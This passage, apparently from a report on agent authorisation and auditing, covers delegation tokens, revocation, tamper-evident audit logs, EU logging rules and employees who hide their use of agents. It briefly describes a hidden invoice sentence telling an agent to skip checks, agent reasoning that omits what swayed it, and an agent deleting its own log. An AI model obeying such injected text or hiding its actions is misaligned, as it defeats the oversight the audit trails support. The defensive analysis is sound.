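| Attack | Ordinary signed token | AIP |
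|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the permitted scope | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delegate more often than allowed | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Present an expired token | Blocked | Blocked |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delegate without giving a reason | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Alter a character in the token | Blocked | Blocked |

AIP rejected all 600 attempts. This shows that the software applies its rules correctly, but it is little evidence of how AIP would fare against a determined attacker. Repeating the same attack 100 times adds hardly any information when the check returns the same result each time. The comparison with ordinary tokens also favours AIP, because they have no rule about giving reasons. An agent can satisfy AIP's rule with any text, including a false reason.

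The speed results are more convincing, although Prakash ran the tests on a single computer, without a real network between the agents. Prakash also leaves a comparison with the obvious alternative, a real OAuth system with token exchange, to later work. The paper understates what token exchange can do by stating that it leaves no record of the original chain. Nested `act` fields can provide one, though the record is optional and services can't use it to make access decisions.

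AIP may be most useful where agents currently have no protection. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, which found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol.

### Transaction tokens inside one company

A payment request may pass through several services inside the finance system. A gateway receives it, a second service screens it for fraud, and a third writes it to the ledger. If each service calls the next under its own name, the ledger may record only that the fraud-screening service sent the payment.

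Transaction tokens address this. When a request enters the company's systems, a token service issues a short-lived token that describes the request and the user behind it. The token travels with the request from service to service. A draft extension for agents adds fields for the agent and the person it represents. The ledger could then record both Dana and the payments agent, no matter how many services handled the request in between.

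Prakash criticises the extension because it works only within one trust domain and doesn't narrow authority at each step. These limits matter less if a company uses transaction tokens for what they suit, carrying identity through services it already controls. The payments agent can use token exchange to reach the finance system, and the finance system can use a transaction token internally. Both methods must describe the agent in the same way, or the link between Dana and the agent may be lost when one token replaces the other. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common structure for the `act` field in access tokens, transaction tokens and the signed assertions that a program can exchange for an access token.

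### Crossing into another company

The supplier-check agent might also ask an outside credit agency about a supplier. The agency has its own authorisation server and no reason to accept a token issued by Dana's employer. Jones leaves open who should trust whom, as the token exchange standard sets no requirements for this. The two companies could agree to accept each other's tokens, which is workable for one credit agency, but making the same agreement with each of forty suppliers would be tedious.

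Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, proposes a way for companies to connect without such an agreement for every pair. Hardt edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, but AAuth is a new protocol. Every running agent has its own key and signs every request with it. A "person server" represents the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, and an "access server" makes decisions for the service that the agent wants to use. If Dana's employer ran the person server and the agency ran an access server, a request would go like this:

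1. The supplier-check agent asks the agency for a credit report, with a token from the employer's person server that identifies who the agent is acting for.
2. The agency returns a signed description of the access the agent needs.
3. The agent sends this description to the person server.
4. The person server decides whether the request is acceptable, asks Dana if necessary, and contacts the agency's access server.
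5. The access server applies the agency's own rules and issues a token tied to the agent's key.
6. The agent signs its request with that key and presents the token.

AAuth also offers simpler arrangements. A service that only needs to recognise the agent can verify its signature and skip the rest.

In the exchange above, the agency never receives the agent's identifier. It identifies Dana, or the company, by an identifier that no other service should receive, so two agencies couldn't match their records by comparing tokens. This partly addresses Flanagan's concern about linked identifiers, but it also means the agency's log can't show which agent made the request. The person server keeps that information, so an investigator would need records from both companies.

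Hardt also rejects strict attenuation between services, which would require every step to have less authority than the last. That rule would block an ordinary purchase. A travel agent program may ask a booking site to reserve a flight, and the booking site then asks a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the traveller nor the program could have done directly. Hardt instead has the person server evaluate each step separately.

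The booking-site example is consistent with attenuation, because the site charges cards under its own contract with the processor, a power the traveller never had to pass on. A sensible rule for Dana's company is that nobody may widen the authority that comes from Dana. If the supplier-check agent can search a credit database under a company subscription that Dana can't use, the company should grant that access to the agent separately and record it as the agent's own.

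AAuth's rules are stricter for agents that create helpers. A helper gets its own key and an identifier that extends its parent's, and it must come from the same provider as the parent. It can't create helpers of its own. It also can't request authority for itself, so the parent has to obtain every token for it. If an outside firm provides the supplier-check agent, that agent can't be a helper of Dana's payments agent and has to take part as an independent agent.

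### Revoking authority at every hop

Suppose the company withdraws the payments agent's authority at noon. The agent's token expires at 12:15. But at 11:58, the supplier-check agent exchanged a token for a new one that lasts an hour. The supplier database will accept that new token until 12:58 unless the company has arranged otherwise.

This happens because a token exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. Jones notes that a company may want to pass revocations on, but the standard doesn't give a general way to do so. The simplest precaution is for the server never to issue a token that outlasts the one it replaces. The supplier-check agent's access would then end by 12:15. AIP applies the same limit by requiring that no block expire later than the block before it. However, its first version has no working revocation system and relies on tokens that last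 less than an hour.

Hardt's draft specifies how revoking one token cascades to others. The person server keeps a record of each identity token it issues and of any earlier token that led to it. When it revokes an identity token, it notifies the service the token was for and every access server that received it. Those access servers then revoke the tokens they issued based on it. The draft also recommends, but doesn't require, that the person server follow its records to later steps in the chain and revoke those tokens too.

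The server that started the cascade gets an answer only when every notification has succeeded or definitely failed. An access server reports services that don't support revocation separately from those that didn't respond, so the person server can retry the ones that didn't respond. Dana's company should want this kind of report, because an administrator who clicks "revoke" may otherwise assume that every service has stopped accepting the agent.

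A service that never receives the notice keeps accepting the token until it expires. In AAuth, that takes up to an hour for most tokens, but up to 24 hours if a service accepts an agent's identity token directly. Hardt advises anyone who needs immediate termination to use shorter-lived tokens instead of relying on a notice to reach every service. For payments, a lifetime of a few minutes would be reasonable.

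A cascade doesn't undo completed work, either. If the supplier-check agent has already approved a supplier, the payments agent may still have that approval, so the company has to withdraw it and cancel any scheduled payment.

### Valid authority and the wrong purpose

If a forged invoice had misled the payments agent, genuine signatures and narrower authority at every step of the chain would not have stopped the wrong payment, because the 4,800 euros would still have been within the agent's limit.

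The chain proves that Dana authorised the payments agent to prepare payments and that the payments agent authorised the supplier check, but not that Dana wanted this payment. Prakash accepts that AIP can't prevent an agent from misusing permissions it has been given, or two agents from doing so together.

AIP's reason field doesn't solve the problem, because the agent that delegates the work also writes the reason. An agent misled by the forged invoice would honestly write "check bank details on an invoice". AIP also lets the last agent add a signed block that describes the result, but by default this proves only what the agent reported. Another party can also check and sign the result, which is more useful if that party has independent information, such as a phone number for the supplier that didn't come from the invoice.

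Hardt tries to make purpose part of the decision through "missions". The agent proposes a description of its task in ordinary language, and the person approves it. The person server then compares each request with the mission and with what the agent has done so far. Hardt's example is a $10,000 flight for a weekend trip. A fixed rule about booking flights might allow it, but anybody who knew the trip's purpose would question it. The person can make this judgement or leave it to another program, including an AI agent.

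Missions would probably catch some bad requests that a list of permissions would miss, such as an attempt to change a supplier's record during a routine payment run. A forged invoice is harder to catch because paying it looks like what Dana asked for. The invoice could also fool an AI agent that reviews requests, if that agent reads it or relies on the payments agent's explanation.

### Extending OAuth or starting again

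Most of these proposals extend OAuth. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover identity across organisations, evidence of the user's consent, and delegation over several hops. McGuinness fills gaps in token exchange, as do Prasad and colleagues, and AIMS takes the same approach to agent identity. South and colleagues also build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, partly because widely used software already exists for renewing and revoking their tokens. A company that has an OAuth server can add these features one at a time.

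Someone has to do the difficult work of making all the parts compatible. Two companies could each follow the standards and still be unable to read each other's delegation chains, because one includes earlier actors and the other leaves them out.

Hardt argues that OAuth rests on the wrong assumptions for agents. OAuth is designed for applications that register with each authorisation server in advance, and the identifier an application receives at one server is not valid at another. That worked when developers knew which services their software would use, but an agent may discover a service during a task. Hardt points to the Model Context Protocol, which adopted OAuth and then needed automatic registration. An agent that registers this way still gets a different identifier at every server.

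Detailed permissions raise a similar problem. The precise payment rule in the previous section works because Dana's company wrote both the rule and the software that enforces it. A credit agency would not know what `uses_per_invoice` means. Hardt thinks it is hopeless to get thousands of unrelated services to agree on such vocabularies, which is one reason missions use ordinary language.

Some of Hardt's other objections are weaker. OAuth tokens are often bearer tokens, but DPoP can tie them to a key. Kasselman and colleagues also let an application use the same web address as its OAuth identifier everywhere. AAuth itself reuses HTTP message signatures, a common token format and much of OpenID Connect's vocabulary, so it isn't an entirely fresh start. A service can also keep its existing OAuth system behind AAuth.

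The better choice depends on whether authority stays within one organisation or passes between many. Inside Dana's company, extending OAuth is clearly preferable, because one authorisation server handles every exchange and the employer controls the services. A new protocol would require changes to the finance system for little benefit. Hardt has a much stronger case for AAuth when agents deal with many organisations with which they have no prior relationship and no shared server. But AAuth will help there only if those organisations adopt it, and a company can't count on that yet.

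### Two proposals called AAuth

*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), which is unrelated to Hardt's proposal of the same name, extends OAuth for agents that people reach by telephone or text message. An ordinary OAuth login sends the user to a web page, which isn't possible in a phone call. The agent instead asks the user for identifying details during the conversation and uses the answers to obtain a limited token.

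Rosenberg and White want to prevent a language model from inventing those details and acting as the wrong person. A caller who knew Dana's personal details might still try to pass as Dana, so a company shouldn't let an agent prepare payments on this evidence alone.

*AAuth* (White, 2025) described the original version of the idea, which later changed considerably. In that version, agents have long-lived identities, give a reason each time they request a user's consent, and then wait for the answer.

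| | Hardt's AAuth | Rosenberg and White's AAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Draft name | draft-hardt-oauth-aauth-protocol | draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth |
| Relation to OAuth | A new protocol that can work alongside it | An extension of OAuth 2.1 |
| Main use | Agents that use services across organisations | Agents that people reach by phone or text |
| Latest revision | Revision 11, 25 September 2026 | Revision 01, 19 October 2025 |
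| Status | Active individual draft, expires 29 March 2027 | Expired in April 2026 and archived |

Neither draft is a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted either. Hardt's draft is also changing quickly. The IETF's record shows Hardt published the first revision under its current name on 29 April 2026, and five more between 15 and 17 June alone. If a vendor tells Dana's company that its product supports AAuth, the company should ask for the draft's full name and revision number.

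## Keeping records that show who did what

The 12:40 payment involved several systems, including the mail server, both agents, the supplier database and the finance system. Each may keep its own log. To trace the payment, an investigator needs the right facts in those logs and a way to match entries across them. Records that meet both conditions form an audit trail.

### What the records have to contain

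| Field | Question it answers | For the 12:40 payment |
|---|---|---|
| User | For whom did the agent act? | Dana |
| Agent and instance | Which software acted, and in which session? | The payments agent, session 58 |
| Model and configuration version | What was the agent running at the time? | The exact model version and a hash of the standing instructions |
| Authority | What permitted the action? | The token's identifier, scope and limit |
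| Instruction | What did the user ask for? | "Pay the invoices due this week" |
| Inputs | What had the agent read before it chose? | The invoice and the supplier-check agent's answer |
| Tool call | What exactly did the agent request? | A payment of 4,800 euros to an account ending in 7714 |
| Result | What happened? | The finance system accepted the payment |
| Approval | Did a person consider this payment, and what did that person see? | Nobody did |
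| Time | When did it happen? | 12:40 on Thursday |
| Shared identifier | Which entries in other systems belong to the same task? | task-2291 |

An agent's choices depend on what it has just read, so the audit trail needs to include the inputs exactly as the agent received them. A link to a supplier's record isn't enough, because someone may correct that record soon afterward.

Approval records should also include what the approver saw, such as the list of 14 payments that Dana approved on screen, because a compromised agent could display one account number and submit another.

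Ordinary logs of AI systems record only part of who did what. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), they typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or human oversight that didn't work. Such failures may never appear as errors, as when the company paid the wrong account even though every tool call succeeded.

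### How records from different systems fit together

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that each participant record its own part of a task. The finance system would record the payment request that reached it, whatever the agent later reports about that request. Their design has four types of record:

- Interaction records cover instructions, replies, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents.
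- Action records cover calls to tools and services.
- Delegation records show who passed which authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records show each change in what an agent may do, such as a new permission, an expiry or a revocation.

An action record for the payment could look like this. The structure follows the draft's example, which concerns a calendar entry, with fields for the amount and account added:

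```
{
  "event_id": "act-118",
  "trace_id": "task-2291",
  "parent_id": "int-003",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-03T12:40:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "payments-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "dana" },
  "action": {
    "target": "finance.company.example",
    "operation": "prepare_payment",
    "amount_eur": 4800,
    "payee_account": "ending 7714"
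  },
  "delegation_chain": ["dana", "payments-agent"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["payments.prepare"],
    "expires_at": "2026-12-03T12:45:00Z"
  }
}
```

Every record of the task has the same `trace_id`, whichever system wrote it. The `parent_id` identifies the event that led to this one, which here is the supplier-check agent's answer. An investigator can follow these links from the payment back to Dana's instruction. The links also show the real order of events when clocks differ, such as when the finance system's clock runs three minutes slow and the payment seems to come before the supplier check.

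The authorisation transition records let an investigator work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. Suppose the company revoked the agent's access at 12:50. The agent's current settings would show that it can't make payments, even though it was allowed to make the payment at 12:40.

The example has no field for the model version. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let a record include or link to attestation evidence about what was running and how it was configured. A company without such evidence should add the version as an ordinary field.

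All of this works only if each system passes the identifiers on, either in web request headers or inside the access token. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie, an API key or a home-made session token instead of OAuth. Many companies will face that problem. A finance system that accepts only a shared key can't receive the identifiers in a token, and if it also ignores the headers, an investigator has to match entries by time and amount.

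### The wrong payment in three logs

The finance system's log might contain only this line:

`12:40 user=dana action=prepare_payment amount=4800 account=7714`

If the agent has its own identity, the line could be:

`12:40 user=dana agent=payments-agent session=58 action=prepare_payment amount=4800 account=7714`

With a full audit trail, the investigator can assemble the whole task from several systems:

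| Time | Recorded by | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Chat application | Dana tells the payments agent to pay the invoices due this week |
| 12:31 | Mail server | The payments agent opens an invoice for 4,800 euros, payable to account 7714 |
| 12:36 | Authorisation server | The supplier-check agent gets permission to read supplier records |
| 12:37 | Supplier database | The supplier-check agent reads the supplier's record, which shows account 7714 and a change on Tuesday |
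| 12:38 | Supplier-check agent | It answers that the account matches |
| 12:40 | Finance system | The payments agent prepares the payment, within its limit and without human approval |

The line with only Dana's name is consistent with every possible explanation. If only the agent can use its key, the line with the agent's name shows that Dana didn't type the payment by hand. But if the key is in a file on Dana's laptop, Dana or a thief could have used it. Even if the key is well protected, the line doesn't show why the agent chose that account.

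The full trail shows that the payments agent copied the account number correctly, and that the supplier-check agent looked up the supplier and gave an accurate answer. But on Tuesday, somebody had changed the supplier's record to match a forged invoice, so the supplier check compared two pieces of information from the same fraudster.

| Explanation | Only Dana's name | Dana and the agent | Full trail |
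|---|---|---|---|
| Dana entered the wrong account by hand | Possible | Ruled out if only the agent can use its key | Ruled out on the same condition |
| A thief used a stolen token | Possible | Ruled out if the token needs the agent's key | Very unlikely, because the earlier steps match the payment |
| The payments agent misread the invoice | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| The supplier-check agent skipped or botched its check | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
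| Somebody had altered the supplier's record | Possible | Possible | Strongly supported |

The investigator still has to find out who made Tuesday's change. If the supplier database recorded it under a service account that six programs share, the investigator cannot trace it to one of them, however good the agents' own records are.

### Protecting records from later changes

An agent that can write files may be able to delete its own log, and it might do so because an attacker told it to or because it was trying to free up disk space. The log therefore belongs in separate storage, where the agent can add entries but can't edit or delete them. The people who run the agent shouldn't control that storage.

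Kühlewind and Birkholz make the same separation because an agent's records about itself may help a developer but can't settle a dispute with an outsider. They also allow a simpler arrangement in which each agent has its own store and sends copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with. If the supplier-check agent consulted a credit agency's agent, each company would hold a copy of the other's account. But each would have to trust the other's operator more than if they used an independent store.

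Hash chaining makes changes visible. The store calculates a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the record, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If the payment is record 500 and somebody changes its account number, *h*₅₀₀ changes, and so does every later hash. An auditor who repeats the calculation will get a different final value from the one the company noted earlier.

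An intruder who controls the record store can alter a record and recalculate all the later hashes, or delete the last 50 records and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. So the company has to regularly send the latest hash to a place the intruder can't reach. If it does this every hour, the intruder can rewrite without detection only the records added since the last hash was sent.

Signatures show who wrote a record. If the finance system signs its records, an intruder in the record store can't forge a payment record without the finance system's key. The intruder could still delete a signed record without invalidating the signatures on the others, so a company also needs hash chaining. An agent that signs records should use its own key. Kühlewind and Birkholz rule out long-lived shared keys for this.

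A transparency log is a list that a separate party keeps and only ever adds to. The company submits a signed record, or just its hash, and gets a receipt showing that the record is on the list. After that, the company can't credibly deny that the record existed in that form, and the log's operator can't show one history to the company and another to an auditor. These logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree, so proving that one record is among a million takes only about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20).

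Kühlewind and Birkholz let each company decide whether to use such a log, and advise companies that fear a dishonest log operator to register records with more than one. For most of what Dana's agent does, a separate store with an hourly hash sent elsewhere seems enough. Receipts are worth adding when the company may have to convince somebody who doesn't trust it, such as an insurer or a supplier that was never paid.

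### When an unaltered record is false

These methods preserve whatever somebody wrote, including mistakes and lies. If the supplier-check agent had answered "the account matches" without opening the supplier's record, the company would have a signed, preserved false statement. It could discover this only from the missing 12:37 entry in the supplier database.

Attestation evidence can show that approved software wrote a record, but not that the record is true. This is the best argument for collecting records from both sides of every call. Kühlewind and Birkholz don't trust the agent at all and trust the record store only in part, so they check both against the records of the services the agent used.

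Missing records are harder to interpret than false ones. If a database has no entry for a lookup, the agent may never have looked, or the database may have failed to log it. Each system can number its records, so that a jump from 611 to 613 shows that one is missing. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all conspire to falsify their records.

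### What an agent's explanation is worth

If the investigator asks the payments agent on Monday, in a new session, why it paid, the model can draw only on the records available to it, because it has no other memory of Thursday. It might answer that the bank details matched the supplier's record, but that would be an inference from the log, which the investigator could have made without the agent.

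Text that the model wrote before the payment is better evidence, because nobody knew then that anything was wrong and the text formed part of the input for the model's next step. Kühlewind and Birkholz include such reasoning in interaction records where the model exposes it. However, the text can leave out whatever swayed the model. For example, an invoice might contain a hidden sentence telling the agent to skip its usual checks, while the agent's written reasoning mentions only the due date.

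An investigator can test an agent's explanation by running the task again with the same model version, settings and inputs, using simulated tools so that no money moves. If the original input contained a hidden sentence, the investigator runs the task perhaps 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it, because a model's output can vary. If the agent pays 19 times with the sentence and once without it, the sentence influenced the decision to pay, regardless of the reasons the agent gave.

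This is another reason to record the inputs and the exact model version, and to investigate quickly, because the test becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model. Without a test, an agent's explanation is useful for deciding where to look, but it is weak evidence of what caused the payment.

### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

A company can choose the fields in its own logs, but errors are harder to trace when agents from several companies take part in a task. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong, and may not be able to tell from three unrelated logs.

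They want the IETF to standardise records for such cases, in an effort called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). Their proposed charter, which they circulated in May 2026, lists an architecture, common record formats, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. It leaves auditing policies and compliance frameworks to others. AUDIT would therefore give Dana's company a way to write records that a credit agency can read, but would not specify which actions to record or how long to keep the records.

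In the same month they asked for a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting where IETF participants discuss whether a subject deserves a working group. Pam Dingle of Microsoft also supports the request. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) presents the work mostly as connecting existing standards for delegation, attestation, transparency logs and web request tracing. Only the data model for the records would be entirely new.

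The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026, and the request's public history gives no reason. AUDIT then got a session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda covered use cases for consumers, companies that manage cloud systems, and recorded conversations, with half an hour to discuss the scope and charter. It barred presentations of particular solutions.

Flanagan confirms that the session took place, but it is unclear whether the IETF will form a working group. The architecture is still an individual draft, and its September version expires on 11 March 2027. Dana's company has no reason to wait for a standard. It can start using a shared identifier and links between records now, and rename the fields later if the IETF chooses different names.

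### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. The duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them:

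| Type of high-risk system | Logging duty applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the guide *Record Keeping*. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, gives the same minimum for the logs that providers hold.

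The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use took place, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act gives no such list for most other high-risk systems, so their providers have to decide what to record to make them traceable.

An agent that prepares supplier payments is probably not high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list that kind of work. If the same company used an agent to sort job applications, the duties would very likely apply. For Dana's agent, financial rules matter more. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers companies' financial reporting, and the EU's payment services directive, PSD2. They read both as requiring that somebody can attribute, authorise and audit each transaction.

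Six months is too short a time to keep agent logs of payments. Accounting and tax rules generally require companies to keep payment records for years, and a supplier may not complain about a missing payment until the annual accounts are prepared. A company that deleted its agent logs after six months could have the invoice and the bank transfer but nothing to connect them.

### Cost, secrecy and staff privacy

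Kühlewind and Birkholz don't measure the time or storage their design would take. A rough calculation suggests that if a company saves the full input to the model, those inputs would take up most of the storage. Suppose a company's agents prepare 1,000 payments a day, and each payment produces 12 structured records of one kilobyte. That is about 4.4 gigabytes a year. Saving the full inputs, at ten calls per payment and 100 kilobytes per call, would add 365 gigabytes. Much of that is repetition, because each call usually includes the text from earlier calls. If the ten calls contain only 200 kilobytes of different text, storing each piece once would reduce the 365 gigabytes to 73.

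None of these amounts is expensive to store. Connecting old systems to the audit trail will probably cost more, and so will employing people who can read it.

Logging can also slow an agent down. If the finance system waits for the log store to confirm each record, a failure of the store stops all payments. If it doesn't wait, a crash may leave a payment with no record. Waiting makes sense for payments and for changes to bank details. The company can accept a small risk of losing the record when an agent opens an email.

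A complete log is also worth stealing, because it may contain contracts, prices and personal details from hundreds of invoices. Carelessly written entries may include working tokens, so the record of an agent's authority should contain the token's identifier, never the token itself.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting only a hash of sensitive content in the shared record and keeping the content somewhere with stricter access controls. A plain hash doesn't hide short or predictable text, since anyone can hash every likely account number until one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret. If a record has to include the content, the company can encrypt that content so that only a particular auditor can read it.

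Even then, an entry in a transparency log reveals that something happened at a certain time. When a task crosses into another company, the shared identifier and the links can reveal how many agents took part and how the first company organises its work. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose replacing the chain of names at the company's boundary with a meaningless identifier that only the sending company can match to the original names.

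Dana's employer can still read the full record, which may include things Dana typed that were unrelated to payments. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a defined purpose for such data and to keep it no longer than necessary for that purpose. Employers could easily overlook that the AI Act lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so a company that ran such a system on Dana's audit records would take on additional duties.

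The records should still include Dana's name despite these problems, but the organization should decide in advance who may read the content and for what purpose. Under one workable rule, two people must agree before anyone opens the text of a conversation, the system records each opening, and Dana can see the entries about Dana's own work.

Flanagan suspects that deciding what information to pass on will be at least as hard as building the mechanisms to carry it. Recording everything about every task would be excessive. Moving a meeting requires little more than the structured record, while paying a new account justifies keeping the full inputs.

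The company can also keep the structured records for as long as it keeps its accounts and delete the text earlier. Somebody with a copy of the invoice could still use the hashes to prove that it is the one the agent read. But the investigator could not rerun the task without recovering the other inputs too, so the company should keep the text at least until suppliers have had a fair chance to complain.

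## Dealing with employees who secretly hand their work to agents

An audit trail covers only the agents that a company knows about. Suppose Dana had set up the payments agent on a private subscription and never mentioned it. The company would have no registry entry or sponsor for it, and the 12:40 payment would look like Dana's own work. Handing work to an agent without the employer's knowledge is called undisclosed delegation.

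Undisclosed delegation ranges from harmless to serious enough to justify dismissal. A company that treats it all as one offence will either punish employees for using an agent to tidy up their emails or overlook those who let a stranger's software into its finance system.

### Four cases that need different responses

| What Dana does | Security and confidentiality | Honesty | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
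| Uses the company's approved assistant and doesn't mention it | No new risk | A problem if Dana denies it, or if somebody relies on Dana having done the work personally | Usually no breach, unless the company requires disclosure |
| Gives a personal agent Dana's work login | Serious risk, however good the work is | The logs attribute the agent's actions to Dana | Usually breaks the rules on passwords and company data |
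| Has an agent do most of the job | Depends on which agent and what it can reach | Dana may be giving a false impression of hours or skill | Often unclear |
| Holds several jobs and has agents do them | One employer's data may reach another | Each employer may believe it has Dana's whole working day | Often breaks terms on working hours or conflicts of interest |

An employer hardly needs to respond when an employee quietly uses an approved tool. Nobody expects Dana to report using a spell checker, and using an assistant to draft a polite reminder to a supplier isn't very different. Quiet use becomes dishonest if Dana signs a form saying "I called the supplier to confirm the new account" when an assistant only compared two documents.

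A personal agent with a work login is the worst case for security. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* describes tests by DTEX, which sells tools for detecting insider threats. DTEX ran Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in a corporate environment and confirmed that it could reach the user's Outlook email, shared company documents, customer data in Salesforce and any other file on the machine. The agent could reach all this because it had the user's access, not because of a software flaw. If Dana also bought the agent privately, the invoices it handles go to a vendor that has no contract with the employer, so the employer can't control how long the vendor keeps them.

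If an agent does most of Dana's job, it is harder to say what is wrong. An employment contract normally requires the employee to do the work, so Dana couldn't send someone else. But the law treats an agent as a tool, and employees have always used tools to finish sooner. Much depends on what the company pays for. Dana is misleading the company if it pays for 40 hours of attention and Dana works 10. The company has lost less if it pays for correct invoices and someone to answer the phone, and gets both. It still carries a risk it doesn't know about, since payments may stop when Dana's subscription to the agent lapses.

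Having several jobs isn't wrong in itself. A 2019 EU directive on transparent and predictable working conditions generally bars employers from forbidding a second job outside agreed working hours, though countries may allow restrictions for reasons such as confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Problems arise when the hours overlap or one agent handles both employers' documents. If Dana's two employers compete for the same contract, the agent could use one company's prices from its stored notes in the other's offer without Dana intending it.

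### How common it is

The best-known estimate is that 57% of employees avoid revealing when they use AI and present AI-generated content as their own. It comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Researchers at the University of Melbourne conducted the survey independently, and the consulting firm KPMG helped to fund it. Shibu (2025), in *Employees Are Secretly Using This Hack to Do Less Work*, reports the 57% as a share of more than 30,000 workers. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* gives the figure for Australia as 51%.

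The 57% figure doesn't show how many employees delegate their jobs to agents. It could include an employee who let ChatGPT reword an email and kept quiet about it, as well as one whose agent works all day. The survey's combined measure of complacent use counts even people who answered "rarely". The figure doesn't distinguish tools that wrote text from tools that logged in and took actions, or show how much of anyone's job the tool did. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, and agents were far less capable then. The share of employees who secretly use agents today could even be higher than 57%, because agents have spread since the survey and people may not admit to hiding their use.

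Surveys by software vendors have similar gaps. EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily* reports that Gusto, a payroll software vendor, found that 45% of US employees had used AI at work without telling their supervisors. That figure also covers any use of AI, not just handing work to agents.

For *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), Okta, which sells identity and access products, had a research firm survey 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026. In the previous six months, 16% had shared login credentials or passwords with an AI tool. Just over half (52%) had at some time used an AI tool for work without explicit approval, and more than 20% of this group had shared logins, which suggests that at least a tenth of the sample had done both.

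The one-in-ten figure is the closest available estimate for personal agents with work logins, but it is loose. Every worker in the sample had used AI in the previous three months, so the share across a whole workforce would be lower. Some of those who shared a login may have given it to an approved tool. The published category also doesn't separate work logins from private ones, and it would include somebody who pasted a password into a chatbot by accident.

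Noah Olson, a software engineer at a small roofing company in Ohio for two years, has described delegating a large part of the job to agents without telling the employer. Shibu, drawing on a Business Insider report, writes that Olson pasted tasks into coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, which finished about half of them. Olson worked around 20 hours a week instead of 40 and spent the rest of the time on Reddit and YouTube. This is Olson's own account of a single job. Neither Gillespie and colleagues nor Okta reports how many people hold several jobs in this way, so it is unknown how common the practice is.

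### Why employees hide it

Employees have good reason to think that honesty will count against them. Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman measured this penalty in six studies, published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. Five were economic games with real money, according to *מחקר* (בליזובסקי, 2026), a report published on an Israeli science news site. Participants chose whether to trust another person, and the choice affected their earnings. The first two studies had 392 and 601 participants. In the sixth, a field study, academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students.

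*Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an experiment in which supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report without judging the quality of the work. They knew whether the employee had used AI. An employee who hadn't used it had a 68% chance of earning their trust, compared with 24% for one who had.

Company policy made a difference, though the two news reports disagree about how much. Tangermann writes that employees lose trust even in workplaces that encourage AI. בליזובסקי reports that trust fell where the company merely allowed AI, but that the drop was too small to be statistically significant where the company actively encouraged it. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, so encouragement probably reduces the penalty but may not remove it. The games may also exaggerate the effect, because a manager who has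 worked with Dana for six years knows much more about Dana than whether Dana used AI for one report.

Thirteen other experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with over 5,000 participants, also found that participants trusted people less if those people disclosed using AI (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) attributes this loss of trust to doubts about whether using AI was legitimate. In an experiment by Atlassian, which sells workplace software, nearly 1,000 US knowledge workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for an important project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the output was identical.

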